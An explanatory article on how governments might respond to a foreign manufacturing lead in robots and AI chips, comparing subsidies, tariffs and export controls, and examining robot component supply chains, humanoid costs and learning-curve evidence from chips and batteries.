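# Industrial policy versus trade restriction as responses to a foreign manufacturing lead in robotics and AI hardware

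## The two responses and the products at stake

Industrial policy is government action meant to change what a country produces, mostly through subsidies, cheap loans and public purchasing. A trade restriction is a rule that limits sales across a border. When a foreign rival makes most of a product that a country's factories and armed forces depend on, the government can use industrial policy to build up domestic production, or trade restrictions to hold the rival back. Most large economies use both.

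The United States now faces this choice over robots. On 28 October 2026 President Donald Trump signed a proclamation on imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts. It uses Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proclamation sets no tariffs for now. Officials must first negotiate with whichever trading partners they choose, and update the president within 180 days. If the talks fail, the options include tariffs, quotas, fees and a programme to encourage investment in US production. The White House argues that the country needs these machines to build aircraft, tanks, ships and munitions, and that US companies do not make enough of them.

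### The instruments

The most direct form of support is a production subsidy, which pays domestic makers for each unit they produce. An investment subsidy covers part of the cost of a plant or its equipment, regardless of how much the plant produces. An entry subsidy makes it cheaper to start a firm in the industry, for instance by providing free land. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reports that China used all three to build up shipbuilding under its 2006–2010 plan. In 2009 China stopped promoting entry and began merging shipyards and reducing their number, and from 2013 the government periodically decided which firms met its standards for priority support.

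Much government support is financial. A state loan offers easier terms than a bank would. A loan guarantee commits the state to repay the lender if the firm cannot. An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, which shares in both losses and gains. Governments also lend to help their firms sell abroad, as Brazil's development bank did for the aircraft maker Embraer in 2023. They can also create demand through public purchasing, either by placing orders themselves or by favouring domestic bidders in their contracts.

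Some government help needs little money. A robot maker may stay out of a country because nobody there makes gearboxes, while gearbox makers stay out because nobody there builds robots. Juhász and colleagues point out that a government could in principle get both groups to commit at the same time, or offer guarantees, which it would not have to pay if the investments succeeded.

Trade restrictions are either import restrictions or export controls. Among import restrictions, a tariff taxes foreign goods entering the home market, a quota caps their quantity and an import ban shuts them out. An export control bans the sale of specified goods or technology to foreign buyers or requires a licence for it.

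Import restrictions and export controls have nearly opposite effects on domestic firms. An import restriction gives domestic makers customers who would otherwise have bought from the rival, but only in the home market. In third countries, they still have to compete with the rival's prices. An export control is meant to slow the rival by withholding something the rival cannot yet make well, but domestic makers lose sales as a result.

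Official reasons do little to distinguish import restrictions from export restrictions. Martín Espejo (2026), in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, studied measures by China, the European Union and the United States from 2009 to 2024. When governments gave a reason for either kind of restriction, it was disproportionately national security, geopolitics or security of supply. US export controls on advanced chips explicitly aim to constrain an adversary's capabilities, but a tariff justified on security grounds may simply protect a domestic producer. A tariff may also have a purpose unrelated to protection. The October proclamation cites cybersecurity vulnerabilities in components from unnamed foreign entities, and subsidizing a domestic maker would not remove compromised parts from factories that have already bought them. Export restrictions have tended to stay in force, whereas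 import barriers have been easier to reverse.

Industrial policy and trade restriction overlap when a tariff is meant to nurture a new domestic industry. Economists count such a tariff as industrial policy because it changes what the country produces. *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), lists import and export barriers among 58 instruments of industrial policy.

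Governments are using both responses at once on the products at stake. Global Trade Alert, an independent project that logs government measures affecting trade, recorded 823 developments in June 2026. The main trends identified in *GTA Monthly Roundup* (Angeles and Sancho, 2026) include faster support for AI, chips and quantum technology, and tighter export controls across major economies.

### Robots, parts and AI chips

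A factory robot is usually a programmable arm, bolted to the floor, that welds, paints, lifts or assembles. The United States installed almost 38,500 of them in 2025. A humanoid robot has a body roughly like a person's, with arms and usually legs, so that it can work in places designed for people. Its makers hope to sell one machine that can do many jobs, whereas a factory arm typically repeats a single task.

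An electric motor moves each joint of a factory arm or humanoid robot, usually with the help of strong permanent magnets made from rare-earth metals. The motor spins fast but weakly, so a precision gearbox called a speed reducer makes the movement slower and stronger. Where a limb has to push in a straight line, as in many humanoid legs, a precision screw converts the rotation. Sensors measure the joint's angle and the force on it, and the controller corrects the movement many times a second. A typical factory arm has six joints and a humanoid has several times as many, so a lead in parts matters even more in humanoids.

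Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, a newsletter article on the robotics business, places the bottleneck in robot components, their materials, and the machines that make them, rather than in the finished robot. For example, the article found no confirmed volume builder in the United States of the machines that grind small gears. This complicates any policy aimed at robots. A tariff on finished robots still lets a domestic assembler use foreign motors and gearboxes, so dependence on foreign suppliers shifts from robots to their parts. Extending the tariff to parts raises the assembler's costs.

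An AI accelerator is a chip designed for training and running AI models. It performs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor handles a wider range of tasks but does far fewer operations in parallel. Chip design and chip manufacturing are separate businesses, often in different countries. Manufacturing depends on specialised machines that print circuit patterns with light, lay down and etch away thin films of material, and inspect the result. Imports of chips and chipmaking machines have had their own Section 232 proclamation since January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Unlike in robotics, the United States and its allies lead in advanced AI chips and China is trying to catch up, so export controls come up far more often for chips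 than for robots.

Nearly everything on this list is a capital good, a product bought to make other products. A tariff on robots therefore falls on manufacturers, such as carmakers and munitions plants, rather than on consumers, as a tariff on shoes does. Those manufacturers may be the same ones the government wanted to strengthen.

### Four goals

Politicians who call for action against a foreign lead can have different goals. One is cheaper goods, which make it less expensive to automate factories and expand data centres. Another is domestic jobs and income. A third is secure supply, so that production can continue if the rival stops selling or a war closes the shipping lanes. A fourth is a lead over the rival, which a government may pursue even if it makes its own country poorer.

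Suppose a country uses 100,000 speed reducers a year. Foreign makers sell them for $1,000 each, and domestic makers would have to charge $1,400 to cover their costs (all figures are invented).

- If the goal is cheap robots, the government should let its robot makers go on importing, at least for as long as the foreign price holds.
- If it wants the jobs, a production subsidy of $400 a unit would bring all the work home for $40 million a year, and robot makers would pay no more than before.
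- Security in a crisis takes less. A stockpile, plus domestic capacity for 20,000 units a year, might be enough to keep essential plants running. The subsidy would then cost $8 million a year, plus whatever the stockpile costs, and a contract with a supplier in an allied country might be cheaper still.
- For a lead over the rival, none of this does much, since the rival keeps its gearbox plants and its know-how. The government would have to find something that the rival buys from it and cannot replace, such as AI accelerators, and stop selling it.

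The market will not meet all four goals on its own. A robot maker that switches to a cheaper foreign gearbox saves money but also makes the country slightly more vulnerable, an effect that does not appear in the company's accounts. Juhász and colleagues call this a national security externality, and they see a similar gap between private and public benefit where good jobs hold a community together.

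Governments also don't always pursue a goal with the instrument one would expect. A briefing paper from CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, describes the United States using tariff threats to secure supply, a goal that might seem to call for domestic plants. Under that pressure, Indonesia agreed in early 2026 to lift export restrictions on critical minerals in return for a US tariff of 19% on its goods instead of the threatened 32%. Indonesia effectively gave up its strategy of processing those minerals at home, which it had followed for nearly two decades.

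The reasons governments give for their measures have also changed. Before 2017, both China and the United States usually cited competitiveness. Martín Espejo finds that by 2020–2022 the United States cited security or geopolitics for more than a third of the measures for which it gave a reason, and that share kept rising afterward. China continued to cite competitiveness most often.

### Which instruments governments use most

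Governments appear to strongly prefer support to import protection. In the best-known count of industrial policies, Juhász and colleagues report that subsidies and export-related measures, such as loans to foreign buyers, made up almost 90% of industrial policy interventions worldwide from 2010 to 2022. Import tariffs made up less than 1.2%.

In *Measuring Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and colleagues (2025) set out to classify policies by what governments meant to achieve, whatever the instrument. Research assistants read 2,932 policy descriptions from the Global Trade Alert database and marked whether each one stated a goal of changing what the country produces. By this criterion, a Brazilian tariff meant to strengthen the national IT sector counts as industrial policy, but a Pakistani import duty meant to raise revenue does not. The team then trained a language model on these labels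 and ran it over all 47,283 entries. The model agreed with the human labels on 94% of the descriptions held out for testing.

The 1.2% includes only tariffs with a stated industrial goal, so it does not measure how common tariffs are. In Global Trade Alert's *Activity Tracker*, which applies no filter for goals, import tariffs are the third most common instrument, with 9,990 entries against 12,835 for financial grants and 12,178 for state loans. Most of those tariff entries state no industrial goal. Evenett and colleagues object that this partly reflects how people write the entries, because a subsidy programme tends to come with a paragraph on its purpose, while a tariff entry is often short and factual. The 1.2% therefore probably leaves out some tariffs that were meant to build an industry.

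The database also counts policies of very different sizes equally. A loan to a single firm is one entry, and so is China's consolidation of its entire shipbuilding sector. Where a government publishes its awards firm by firm, each award adds another entry, and the database may log the same programme both when it is announced and when the money is paid out. This inflates the number of subsidies. Juhász and colleagues tested the effect by leaving out every firm-level measure, and separately by counting the agencies involved instead of the policies. Subsidies and export measures were still close to ten times as common as tariffs, so the ranking looks reliable even if the exact percentages do not.

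The count also omits subsidies that appear only in companies' own disclosures, and this omission has the opposite effect. These make up most of the Chinese subsidies in the database, so China, the rival that most of this debate is about, is not listed among the ten heaviest users. Martín Espejo, using a broader dataset, finds that financial support made up roughly 85 to 97% of measures in both China and the European Union in every period up to 2024. The United States relied noticeably more on trade restrictions.

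The mix may also have changed since 2022. Teneo's *The New Age of Industrial Policy* (2026), a consultancy's report, puts import barriers at 27% of measures in 2025 and domestic subsidies at 26%. It covers only protectionist measures, and its database includes any that affect a list of strategic products, whether or not the government gave a reason. Its figures are therefore a poor comparison for the 1.2%, but they show how much the answer depends on which measures are counted.

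A count of policy measures doesn't show how much money or trade each one affects. A tariff on every imported robot could matter more than a hundred small loans. Global Trade Alert's *New Industrial Policy Observatory (NIPO)* (2026) now records the value of subsidies and the trade each measure covers, where figures are available.

The count is also less useful as a guide for a government that is behind in robots, because Juhász and colleagues found that new industrial policies in rich countries went mostly to sectors that were already strong exporters. Much of that 90% therefore supported established exporters, so the popularity of subsidies in rich countries is weak evidence that they help a country catch up. Evenett and colleagues see a change around 2020, after which governments leaned towards products in which they had no established advantage.

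## Finding where the foreign advantage lies

China leads the world in some robot products and trails in others, so a government has to examine each one separately. It needs to know who makes the product, how much cheaper or better the leader's version is, what causes the gap, and how soon another supplier could step in. The cause is the easiest to get wrong. If a rival's gearboxes are cheap because its plants have already made millions of them, a grant for a new factory will not close the gap by itself, whereas a gap caused by the rival government's subsidies may shrink when the subsidies end.

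### Buying robots and making them

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. The United States installed nearly 38,500, passing Japan to become the second-largest market.

These figures measure demand. A carmaker gains from automation wherever its robots come from, so a country can use many robots but make few. The United States is close to that position. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the ten largest industrial robot companies has its headquarters there. South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country, but only about 40% of its robot materials and parts are made domestically, according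 to The Body Problem's *Sinew*, a newsletter essay on robot supply chains.

China also makes robots on a large scale, though its lead there is smaller. A decade ago it imported nearly three-quarters of the robots it needed. In 2025 Chinese suppliers sold 195,000 robots at home, or 55% of the market, down from 57% in 2024. The dip probably has more to do with who was buying than with Chinese robots getting worse. Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that in 2024 Chinese suppliers provided only 31% of the robots that carmakers in China installed, but 80% of those in food and drink and reportedly all of those in textiles. In 2025 the carmakers bought 38% more robots, while purchases fell by 37% in food and drink and by 92% in textiles, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). That shift alone could have increased foreign brands' share.

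A count of units also overstates the position of Chinese companies, because they mostly sell cheaper models. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, puts the home-grown makers Estun, Siasun and EFORT at less than 2% each of the world market by value. The Swiss-Swedish company ABB has 8.7%, and Kuka, a German company that the Chinese appliance group Midea bought in 2016, has 11.5%. China therefore has a top-five robot maker only if Kuka is classified by its owner rather than by where its engineers are.

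Exports may be a better test than home sales, since Chinese firms have reasons to exaggerate sales at home, where purchases can earn subsidies. China's share of world robot exports rose from 5.9% in 2020 to 16.7% in 2024. Production figures need particular care. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an annual Chinese output of 556,000 industrial robots. By the federation's count, the whole world installed slightly fewer than that in 2024, so the Chinese figure probably uses a wider definition, if it isn't inflated.

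In factory robot arms, the United States mainly trails its allies. It imported $707 million of industrial robots in 2024 and exported $169 million. Japan, Germany and South Korea supply almost 65% of its robotics imports, while China supplies 4.2%. *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery* (2025), a submission to the Commerce Department by the Washington think tank FDD, describes China's role as minor but predicts that it will grow steeply.

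### The parts, one by one

A Chinese robot may contain many foreign parts. Blaugher and colleagues put the domestically made share of China's robot components at 30% overall, but at 80 to 90% for mid-range ones. For the most demanding parts, China still relies mostly on Japan and Europe. In a Chinese ranking cited by MERICS, Japan gets an A for key components such as motors, reducers, screws and sensors, China and Europe get a B, and the United States gets a C.

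Speed reducers for light, compact joints are often strain-wave gears, in which a thin steel cup flexes inside a toothed ring. The Body Problem cites an estimate that Japan's Harmonic Drive group holds roughly 85% of the world market for these gears. The group makes them in Japan, Germany and Massachusetts. Its Chinese challenger, Leaderdrive, has roughly tripled its share of the Chinese market since 2018, and some estimates put it above 30% there, ahead of Harmonic Drive. That is hard to reconcile with an 85% world share, given how much of the world's demand is in China, so the 85% may be out of date or may use a narrower definition of the market. New capacity is slow to build because makers need dedicated tools and precise measuring equipment, and robot companies test a new gear at length before they trust it.

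China is clearly weak in ball screws, in which steel balls roll between the screw and its nut. It imports about 90% of its high-end ones. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special types that position robots precisely. Humanoid legs may instead need planetary roller screws, which use threaded rollers in place of balls and carry heavier loads. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* rates the risk of a shortage as even greater for these than for strain-wave gears. Few companies make them (Sweden's SKF is one), and designers have few alternatives. However, a Chinese company, Xinjian Transmission, reportedly already supplies roller screws for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus.

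Electric motors are much easier to find. Makers of cars, factory equipment and consumer electronics all use similar types, and McKinsey considers a shortage unlikely. The magnets inside the motors are harder to source. China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of the capacity for processing and refining magnets, and it has recently changed its export licensing. Elon Musk has said that magnet supply held back production of Optimus.

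Cameras and laser scanners are also plentiful, thanks to the car industry, but force sensors are not. A six-axis force sensor measures push and twist in every direction, which a robot needs to handle objects without crushing them. A few specialists, such as ATI Industrial Automation in the United States and OnRobot in Denmark, make these sensors. Each one needs careful calibration, most of which is not automated, and carmakers buy too few to bring the cost down. China imports half of its advanced sensors. Touch sensors for robot fingers come mainly from start-ups and research companies, and no design has become standard, so nobody has much of a lead.

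Many robot makers buy actuators, which combine a motor, a gearbox, sensors and electronics in one unit. Actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Tesla reportedly buys them from two Chinese companies, Sanhua and Tuopu, although China imports about 70% of its precision actuators. Chinese firms assemble many of these units around precision parts from Japan and Europe, so a US company that buys from Sanhua may depend on China for assembly and on Japan for the precision parts.

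Japan and Germany are also ahead in the machines that make the parts. Fanuc, Mitsubishi and Siemens together control 69% of China's market for computer-controlled machine tools. Chinese firms have nearly all of the low end but had only 16% of the top tier in 2022, double their 2018 share. The United States produces about $1.1 billion of grinding machines a year and imports roughly $140 million, and China is not among the top three foreign suppliers. The production total covers all types of grinders, so it is consistent with Sun not finding a US company that builds machines for small gears in volume.

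Figures for shares are easier to find than figures for price gaps, which mostly cover whole machines. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. Among individual parts, hands have fallen in price fastest, though Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, reports that the high-precision components have not followed this trend.

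### What a humanoid costs

Chinese companies dominate humanoids far more than factory arms. MERICS counted 12,800 humanoids made in China in 2025, about 90% of the world total. *China builds 85% of the world's humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026) gives a slightly lower share. The counts vary partly because companies and analysts disagree about what a humanoid is. The Chinese maker Unitree reported shipping more than 5,500 in 2025, but the research firm Omdia counted roughly 4,200.

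This lead is in a very small market. China installed more than 25 factory robots for every humanoid it made, and Chan reports that makers struggle to find buyers. The founder of UBTech, another leading Chinese maker, says humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. By June 2026, Morgan Stanley had nonetheless raised its January forecast for the year twice, and it expected annual shipments of 446,000 by 2030, according to an article on the website of the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

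Morgan Stanley estimates that in 2025 the parts for a humanoid robot cost about $46,000 with a Chinese supply chain and nearly $130,000 without Chinese parts. These figures come second-hand from *Humanoid Buy #2*, an investment newsletter (Trader Joe, 2026). McKinsey's range for a typical parts bill, $30,000 to $150,000, is wide enough to include both. The near-threefold gap is plausible, but Chinese suppliers already produce in volume and most others don't, so the gap is a poor guide to what non-Chinese parts would cost if someone ordered 100,000 sets.

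Using Chinese suppliers does not guarantee a cheap robot either. Counterpoint Research estimates that the third version of Tesla's Optimus costs more than $60,000 to make in the second half of 2026, compared with Tesla's long-standing target of $20,000. The hands account for nearly 20% of the estimated parts bill.

Selling prices are a worse guide to the foreign advantage than the cost of parts. Unitree's G1 is only about 1.3 metres tall, and no factory would buy one to do the work of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, yet MERICS treats the two as comparable models when it lists the G1 at about €11,650 and Atlas at more than €120,000. MERICS also lists Tesla's Optimus at about €25,800, far below Counterpoint Research's estimate of what Tesla spends to build it.

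Some Chinese prices reflect low costs. Unitree's average selling price has fallen to about $25,000, yet its gross margin is still around 60%, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). That implies a production cost of roughly $10,000 per robot, before research and overheads. Other companies seem to be selling at a loss. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2*, reports that makers keep cutting prices while much of the industry is unprofitable.

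Even Chinese humanoids are too expensive for most factories. MERICS puts the average price of an industrial model at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. Guotai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, calculated that a humanoid replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year could cost at most 160,000 yuan if it had to pay for itself in two years. For a robot half as efficient as a worker, the same calculation gives a limit of 80,000 yuan.

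### Why Chinese robots are cheaper

Demand at home is the most obvious cause. A supplier that sells 100,000 gearboxes can spread the cost of its tools over all of them. The Body Problem argues that this matters more than anything else, and that no American company building 150 humanoids a year could justify creating its own network of suppliers. South Korea, which has many robots but few home-made parts, is a weak counterexample because it installed only 30,000 robots in 2025, less than a tenth of China's total. China's own car plants are a stronger one, since they buy in enormous numbers and still mostly choose foreign brands. High demand gives domestic makers an opportunity, but buyers who need precision may choose foreign products rather than wait for domestic ones to improve.

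A second advantage is nearby suppliers. An engineer in Shenzhen who needs a different motor can often get one quickly and cheaply. Foreign robot companies that manufactured in China built up many of these supply chains, and Chinese firms later took over and improved them.

Electric vehicles have helped as well. Robots and electric cars both use motors, power electronics, magnets, bearings and batteries. The carmaker GAC uses batteries derived from its cars in its humanoid, and XPeng reuses its self-driving software in its robots. China is strong in most of the parts that cars share with robots, and weaker in force sensors and precision screws, where cars help less. This pattern is consistent with help from the car industry, but it could also arise because the parts that cars do not use are the hardest to make, and Japanese and European companies have been making them for decades.

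Experience itself lowers costs. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes how a company has to build the same robot many times and correct each small mistake, which is easier with affordable factories nearby. It cites as a precedent the Chinese company DJI, whose scale and aggressive pricing drove GoPro and many others out of the drone business.

Chinese robotics also received more than $20 billion in government support in late 2024 and early 2025, according to a Reuters report that Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite, and some cities give buyers discounts. Private investors are covering losses too. Grant-Chapman and colleagues still think that commercial causes probably matter more than policy. Unitree's margin partly supports this view, but a subsidy to one of its suppliers would appear in Unitree's accounts as a lower price for parts.

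All of these causes reinforce one another, and national totals cannot separate them. More specific evidence could:

- Volume: ask a Japanese or American supplier for two quotes. Suppose the $1,400 gearbox from the earlier example would cost $1,100 in an order of 100,000 (again an invented figure). Volume would then explain $300 of the $400 gap with the foreign price.
- Location: follow Chinese suppliers abroad. In February 2026 Thailand approved component factories for five companies that supply Optimus. If their costs stay low there, the advantage lies mostly in what the companies know and can take with them. If costs jump, the network around their Chinese plants matters more.
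- Subsidies: see what happens when they end. When Chinese local governments moved their support from machine tools to robots, Blaugher and colleagues report, some toolmakers went bankrupt. Those firms evidently needed the money. Nobody has run the same test on robot makers, whose support is still growing.
- Shared parts: compare the price gap for motors with the gap for force sensors of similar quality. A much larger gap for motors would point to electric vehicles, though one would have to allow for the difference in experience.

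The Thai factories may be the most informative of these, because most other evidence comes from companies operating in China, where all the causes are present at once.

### What Chinese robot makers need from abroad

Chinese humanoids generally depend on an American company, Nvidia. Its Jetson modules are small computers that fit inside a robot and run its AI models. UBTech, Unitree, AgiBot, Galbot and EngineAI were among the first companies to receive the newest version, Jetson Thor. Many Chinese humanoid makers also use Nvidia's Isaac software, which simulates a robot and its surroundings so that it can practise a movement thousands of times before trying it physically. Unitree trains its robots this way, and Galbot used Isaac to create data on how hands grasp objects.

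*New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*, an October 2025 analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, adds foreign cloud computing and machine tools to the list. American firms are also strong in the software that links robots on an assembly line, as FDD points out, so they earn money from many foreign-made robot arms.

When MERICS wrote its report, US export controls had largely left chips like those in the Jetson alone. These chips are powerful, but they have too little memory bandwidth for training large models and cannot connect to one another as data-centre chips do. It is uncertain how hard they would be to replace. McKinsey sees no shortage of computing hardware for humanoids, and other companies, such as Qualcomm, now sell processors designed for them. The difficulty is getting perception, movement and safety to work together on one system. A Chinese company that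 had to stop using Nvidia's chips would need to redo much of that work, and the most obvious replacements also come from an American company.

### Whether robot parts are like advanced chips

Washington often treats robot parts as a bottleneck comparable to advanced chips. The Business Times' *Why it's nearly impossible to build a robot without China* (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim in its title. With advanced chips, buyers depend on very few suppliers, and a newcomer can spend heavily for years without catching up. China's state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion by 2024, yet in 2023 Chinese toolmakers met only 9.6% of domestic demand for equipment to make 14- to 20-nanometre chips, which are well behind the leading edge.

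A US robot maker could face long waits for strain-wave gears, roller screws and force sensors, but China would have little power to cut it off. One company is far ahead in strain-wave gears, but it produces on three continents, including at a plant in the United States, and Leaderdrive has gained ground on it within a few years. Some robots can also use other types of gearbox. Roller screws and force sensors come from few suppliers too, but the best-known ones are in Europe, Japan and the United States.

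American companies are already building humanoids with fewer Chinese parts. 1X makes its own motors in California, according to Humanoid Guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence*. Figure designed nearly all of its robot itself and has a plant with capacity for 12,000 a year. Boston Dynamics is developing actuators with South Korea's Hyundai Mobis. Taiwan is another possible source. Its manufacturers are moving from single parts to complete actuator modules, according to *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (Lin, 2026).

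The Body Problem concludes that the real problem is cost. Tesla, which has the most ambitious production targets of any US humanoid maker, could use allied suppliers but chooses Chinese ones because they are cheaper, faster and already producing at scale. This seems right for most of the robot. "Nearly impossible" is an exaggeration for a humanoid priced at $130,000, but for now it is close to the truth for one priced at $20,000.

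Magnets are the main exception. One country does 90% of the processing, so magnets resemble advanced chips more than any other robot part does. Even a company that makes its own motors has to buy them.

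## Testing whether domestic production deserves a subsidy

A foreign cost advantage does not justify a subsidy by itself, because a country's factories gain from cheap imports. In the earlier gearbox example, taxpayers spend $40 million a year to bring all production home, and robot makers end up with the same gearboxes at the same price. The new gearbox plants also take engineers and machine tools from other manufacturers, unless the country has plenty of both idle.

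Domestic production deserves a subsidy only if it brings some benefit that the price of an imported part, such as a gearbox, doesn't reflect. It might give firms experience that lowers later costs, win profits that now go abroad, or protect the country if its foreign rival stops selling. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and a government can check many of those conditions before it spends anything.

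### Costs that fall with experience

Learning by doing is the fall in unit cost that comes with cumulative output, meaning everything a producer has made so far. The usual formula for it is Wright's law, after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright:

c(Q) = c(1) × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output, c(1) is the cost of the first unit and b sets the speed of learning. Every doubling of Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). If unit costs fall 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

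Suppose a foreign leader has made 160,000 robots and now makes them for $20,000 each, while a domestic entrant has made 10,000 (all figures are invented). If both firms are on the same learning curve, with cost falling 20% each time cumulative output doubles, the entrant is four doublings behind. Its cost is 1/0.8⁴ = 2.44 times the leader's, or about $48,800. It has to match the leader's price of $20,000, so it loses almost $29,000 on its next robot. The loss per robot shrinks as the entrant gains experience, and disappears when it too has made 160,000. The losses on those 150,000 robots total about $1.0 billion.

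That assumes the leader learns nothing more in the meantime. If it keeps producing, its cost and its price keep falling, and the subsidy has to cover a wider gap:

| Robots the leader makes for each one the entrant makes | Subsidy for the entrant's next 150,000 robots | Leader's cost when the entrant reaches $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 billion | $20,000 |
| 1 | $1.3 billion | $16,200 |
| 4 | $1.8 billion | $12,100 |
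| 16 | $2.4 billion | $8,200 |

In the last row, the leader keeps its 16-to-1 lead in cumulative output, so the entrant's cost stays at 2.44 times the leader's however many robots the entrant makes. An entrant catches up only if its cumulative output grows by a larger percentage than the leader's. That is hard to do in humanoids, where China made roughly nine robots for every one made elsewhere in 2025.

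Even the cheapest version of this programme ends with the entrant making robots for $20,000, the price buyers could have paid for imports. The programme would repay its billion dollars only if the entrant went on to produce robots at a lower cost than the leader, or if its production benefited someone else.

### Who benefits from the learning

If the entrant keeps everything it learns, it has good reason to lose money on its early robots, and private investors have good reason to fund it, because what it learns will save it money later. Chipmakers already behave this way. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Taiwan's chip factories would typically have charged 9% more between 2004 and 2019 if they had ignored the value of future experience.

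A government can still help by giving the firm a long-term loan or taking an equity stake if investors want their money back too soon or cannot judge the technology. If nobody expects the firm ever to repay the money, what it learns is probably not worth the cost.

Firms rarely keep everything they learn to themselves. Engineers change jobs, suppliers use what one customer taught them to serve another, and competitors take products apart. Economists call this a learning spillover. A robot maker that pays for mistakes that other domestic firms then avoid will make fewer robots than would be best for the country. A production subsidy equal to the value of those lessons to the other firms would correct this.

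Firms can also learn from production in other countries, and then part of the subsidy helps foreign competitors. This weakens the case for one country acting alone, even if the world as a whole gains. But it also makes catching up cheaper, because the entrant learns from the leader for free. In the robot example, suppose that each firm learns a third as much from a robot made by the other as from one of its own. The entrant's cost would then be 1.36 times the leader's, instead of 2.44.

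### Evidence from chips and batteries

That one-third estimate comes from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), which uses quarterly data on individual firms for seven generations of memory chips, from 1974 to 1992. When a factory starts making a new chip, as much as 90% of its output can be faulty, and experience can cut that to less than 10%. Costs fell by an average of 20% each time cumulative output doubled. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one.

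Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers learned as much from foreign firms' production as from that of other domestic firms. This conflicted with a claim made by many Americans who wanted a national subsidy, that Japanese firms learned from American ones while Japanese know-how stayed in Japan. They also found that experience with one generation of chips did little to lower the cost of making the next. A government that paid for an early lead might therefore have had to pay again a few years later.

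Goldberg and colleagues used more recent data on other kinds of chips, from a survey of the prices chip designers pay foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They estimate that costs fall 22% with each doubling of cumulative production. A foundry learns about seven times as much from making one more chip itself as from one made in another country. However, the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as many chips as the foundry has, so it probably learns more in total from production abroad than from its own.

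The 22% rate depends heavily on foreign experience. The rate is only 4.5% when the model includes just a foundry's own experience with the same technology, and 12.4% when it also includes the foundry's experience with other technologies. Goldberg and colleagues infer the foreign part from the prices of latecomers such as China, which start out lower than the pioneers' prices did. Heavy subsidies in the first years of production could also explain the low starting prices. They cannot rule this out, but they find low starting prices in every follower country in their data, which makes subsidies a less likely explanation.

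The survey records only where a foundry is, so the model also treats each country as a single producer. It cannot measure how much domestic firms learn from one another, which is the spillover that would best justify a national subsidy. Learning from foreign foundries may not last, either. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that it happens through customers and equipment suppliers who work with foundries in several countries, and companies can choose to end such contacts.

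Goldberg and colleagues also provide evidence on how much of China's advantage comes from subsidies. Chinese support for chips announced from 2010 to 2022 came to $42 for every $1,000 of average annual GDP, compared with $51 in South Korea. The ranking of the two countries is uncertain, because most of the Korean total is a single $72 billion package from 2021 and the count uses announcements rather than payments. Goldberg and colleagues also estimate cost differences that wages, quality and experience do not explain. By this measure, chips were 6.3% cheaper to make in China, 6.8% cheaper in Japan and 4.3% cheaper in the United States than in Taiwan. They attribute these differences to subsidies, though other factors missing from the model could also explain them. China is not exceptional for its size on either measure, but its total support in dollars was far larger than any other country's,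 and foreign firms have to compete against the full amount.

Batteries for electric cars may be a better guide to robots than chips are, since electric cars and robots share many parts. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) finds that battery costs fell 9.2% each time a supplier doubled its cumulative output, after accounting for general technical progress, factory size and material prices. According to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, learning from production accounted for 42% of the fall in costs from 2013 to 2020.

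Battery makers kept only a small share of the benefit from their learning. Most of it went to carmakers and drivers, so without subsidies the industry would have produced too few batteries and learned too slowly. But a country paying for the subsidies captures that benefit only if the carmakers and drivers are its own. SCCEI reports that China kept 93% of the gains from its subsidies for electric-car buyers, because it imported few electric cars and mostly used domestic batteries. The United States and Canada kept 49% of the gains from US subsidies, and the European Union kept only 26% of the gains from its own. A country would probably keep more of the gains from a robot subsidy if its own factories bought most of the robots.

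In 2016 China limited its subsidies to cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers. Chinese battery makers gained experience quickly, but drivers paid more, and producers and buyers in Europe, Japan, South Korea and North America lost an estimated $7.64 billion. Barwick and colleagues calculate that China itself would have lost if it had introduced the same rule five years later, when its suppliers had less left to learn. This suggests that firms could learn more per dollar of support for humanoids, which companies have only begun to make in volume, than for factory arms. But humanoid designs are still changing, and the memory-chip evidence suggests that lessons from one design may not carry over to the next.

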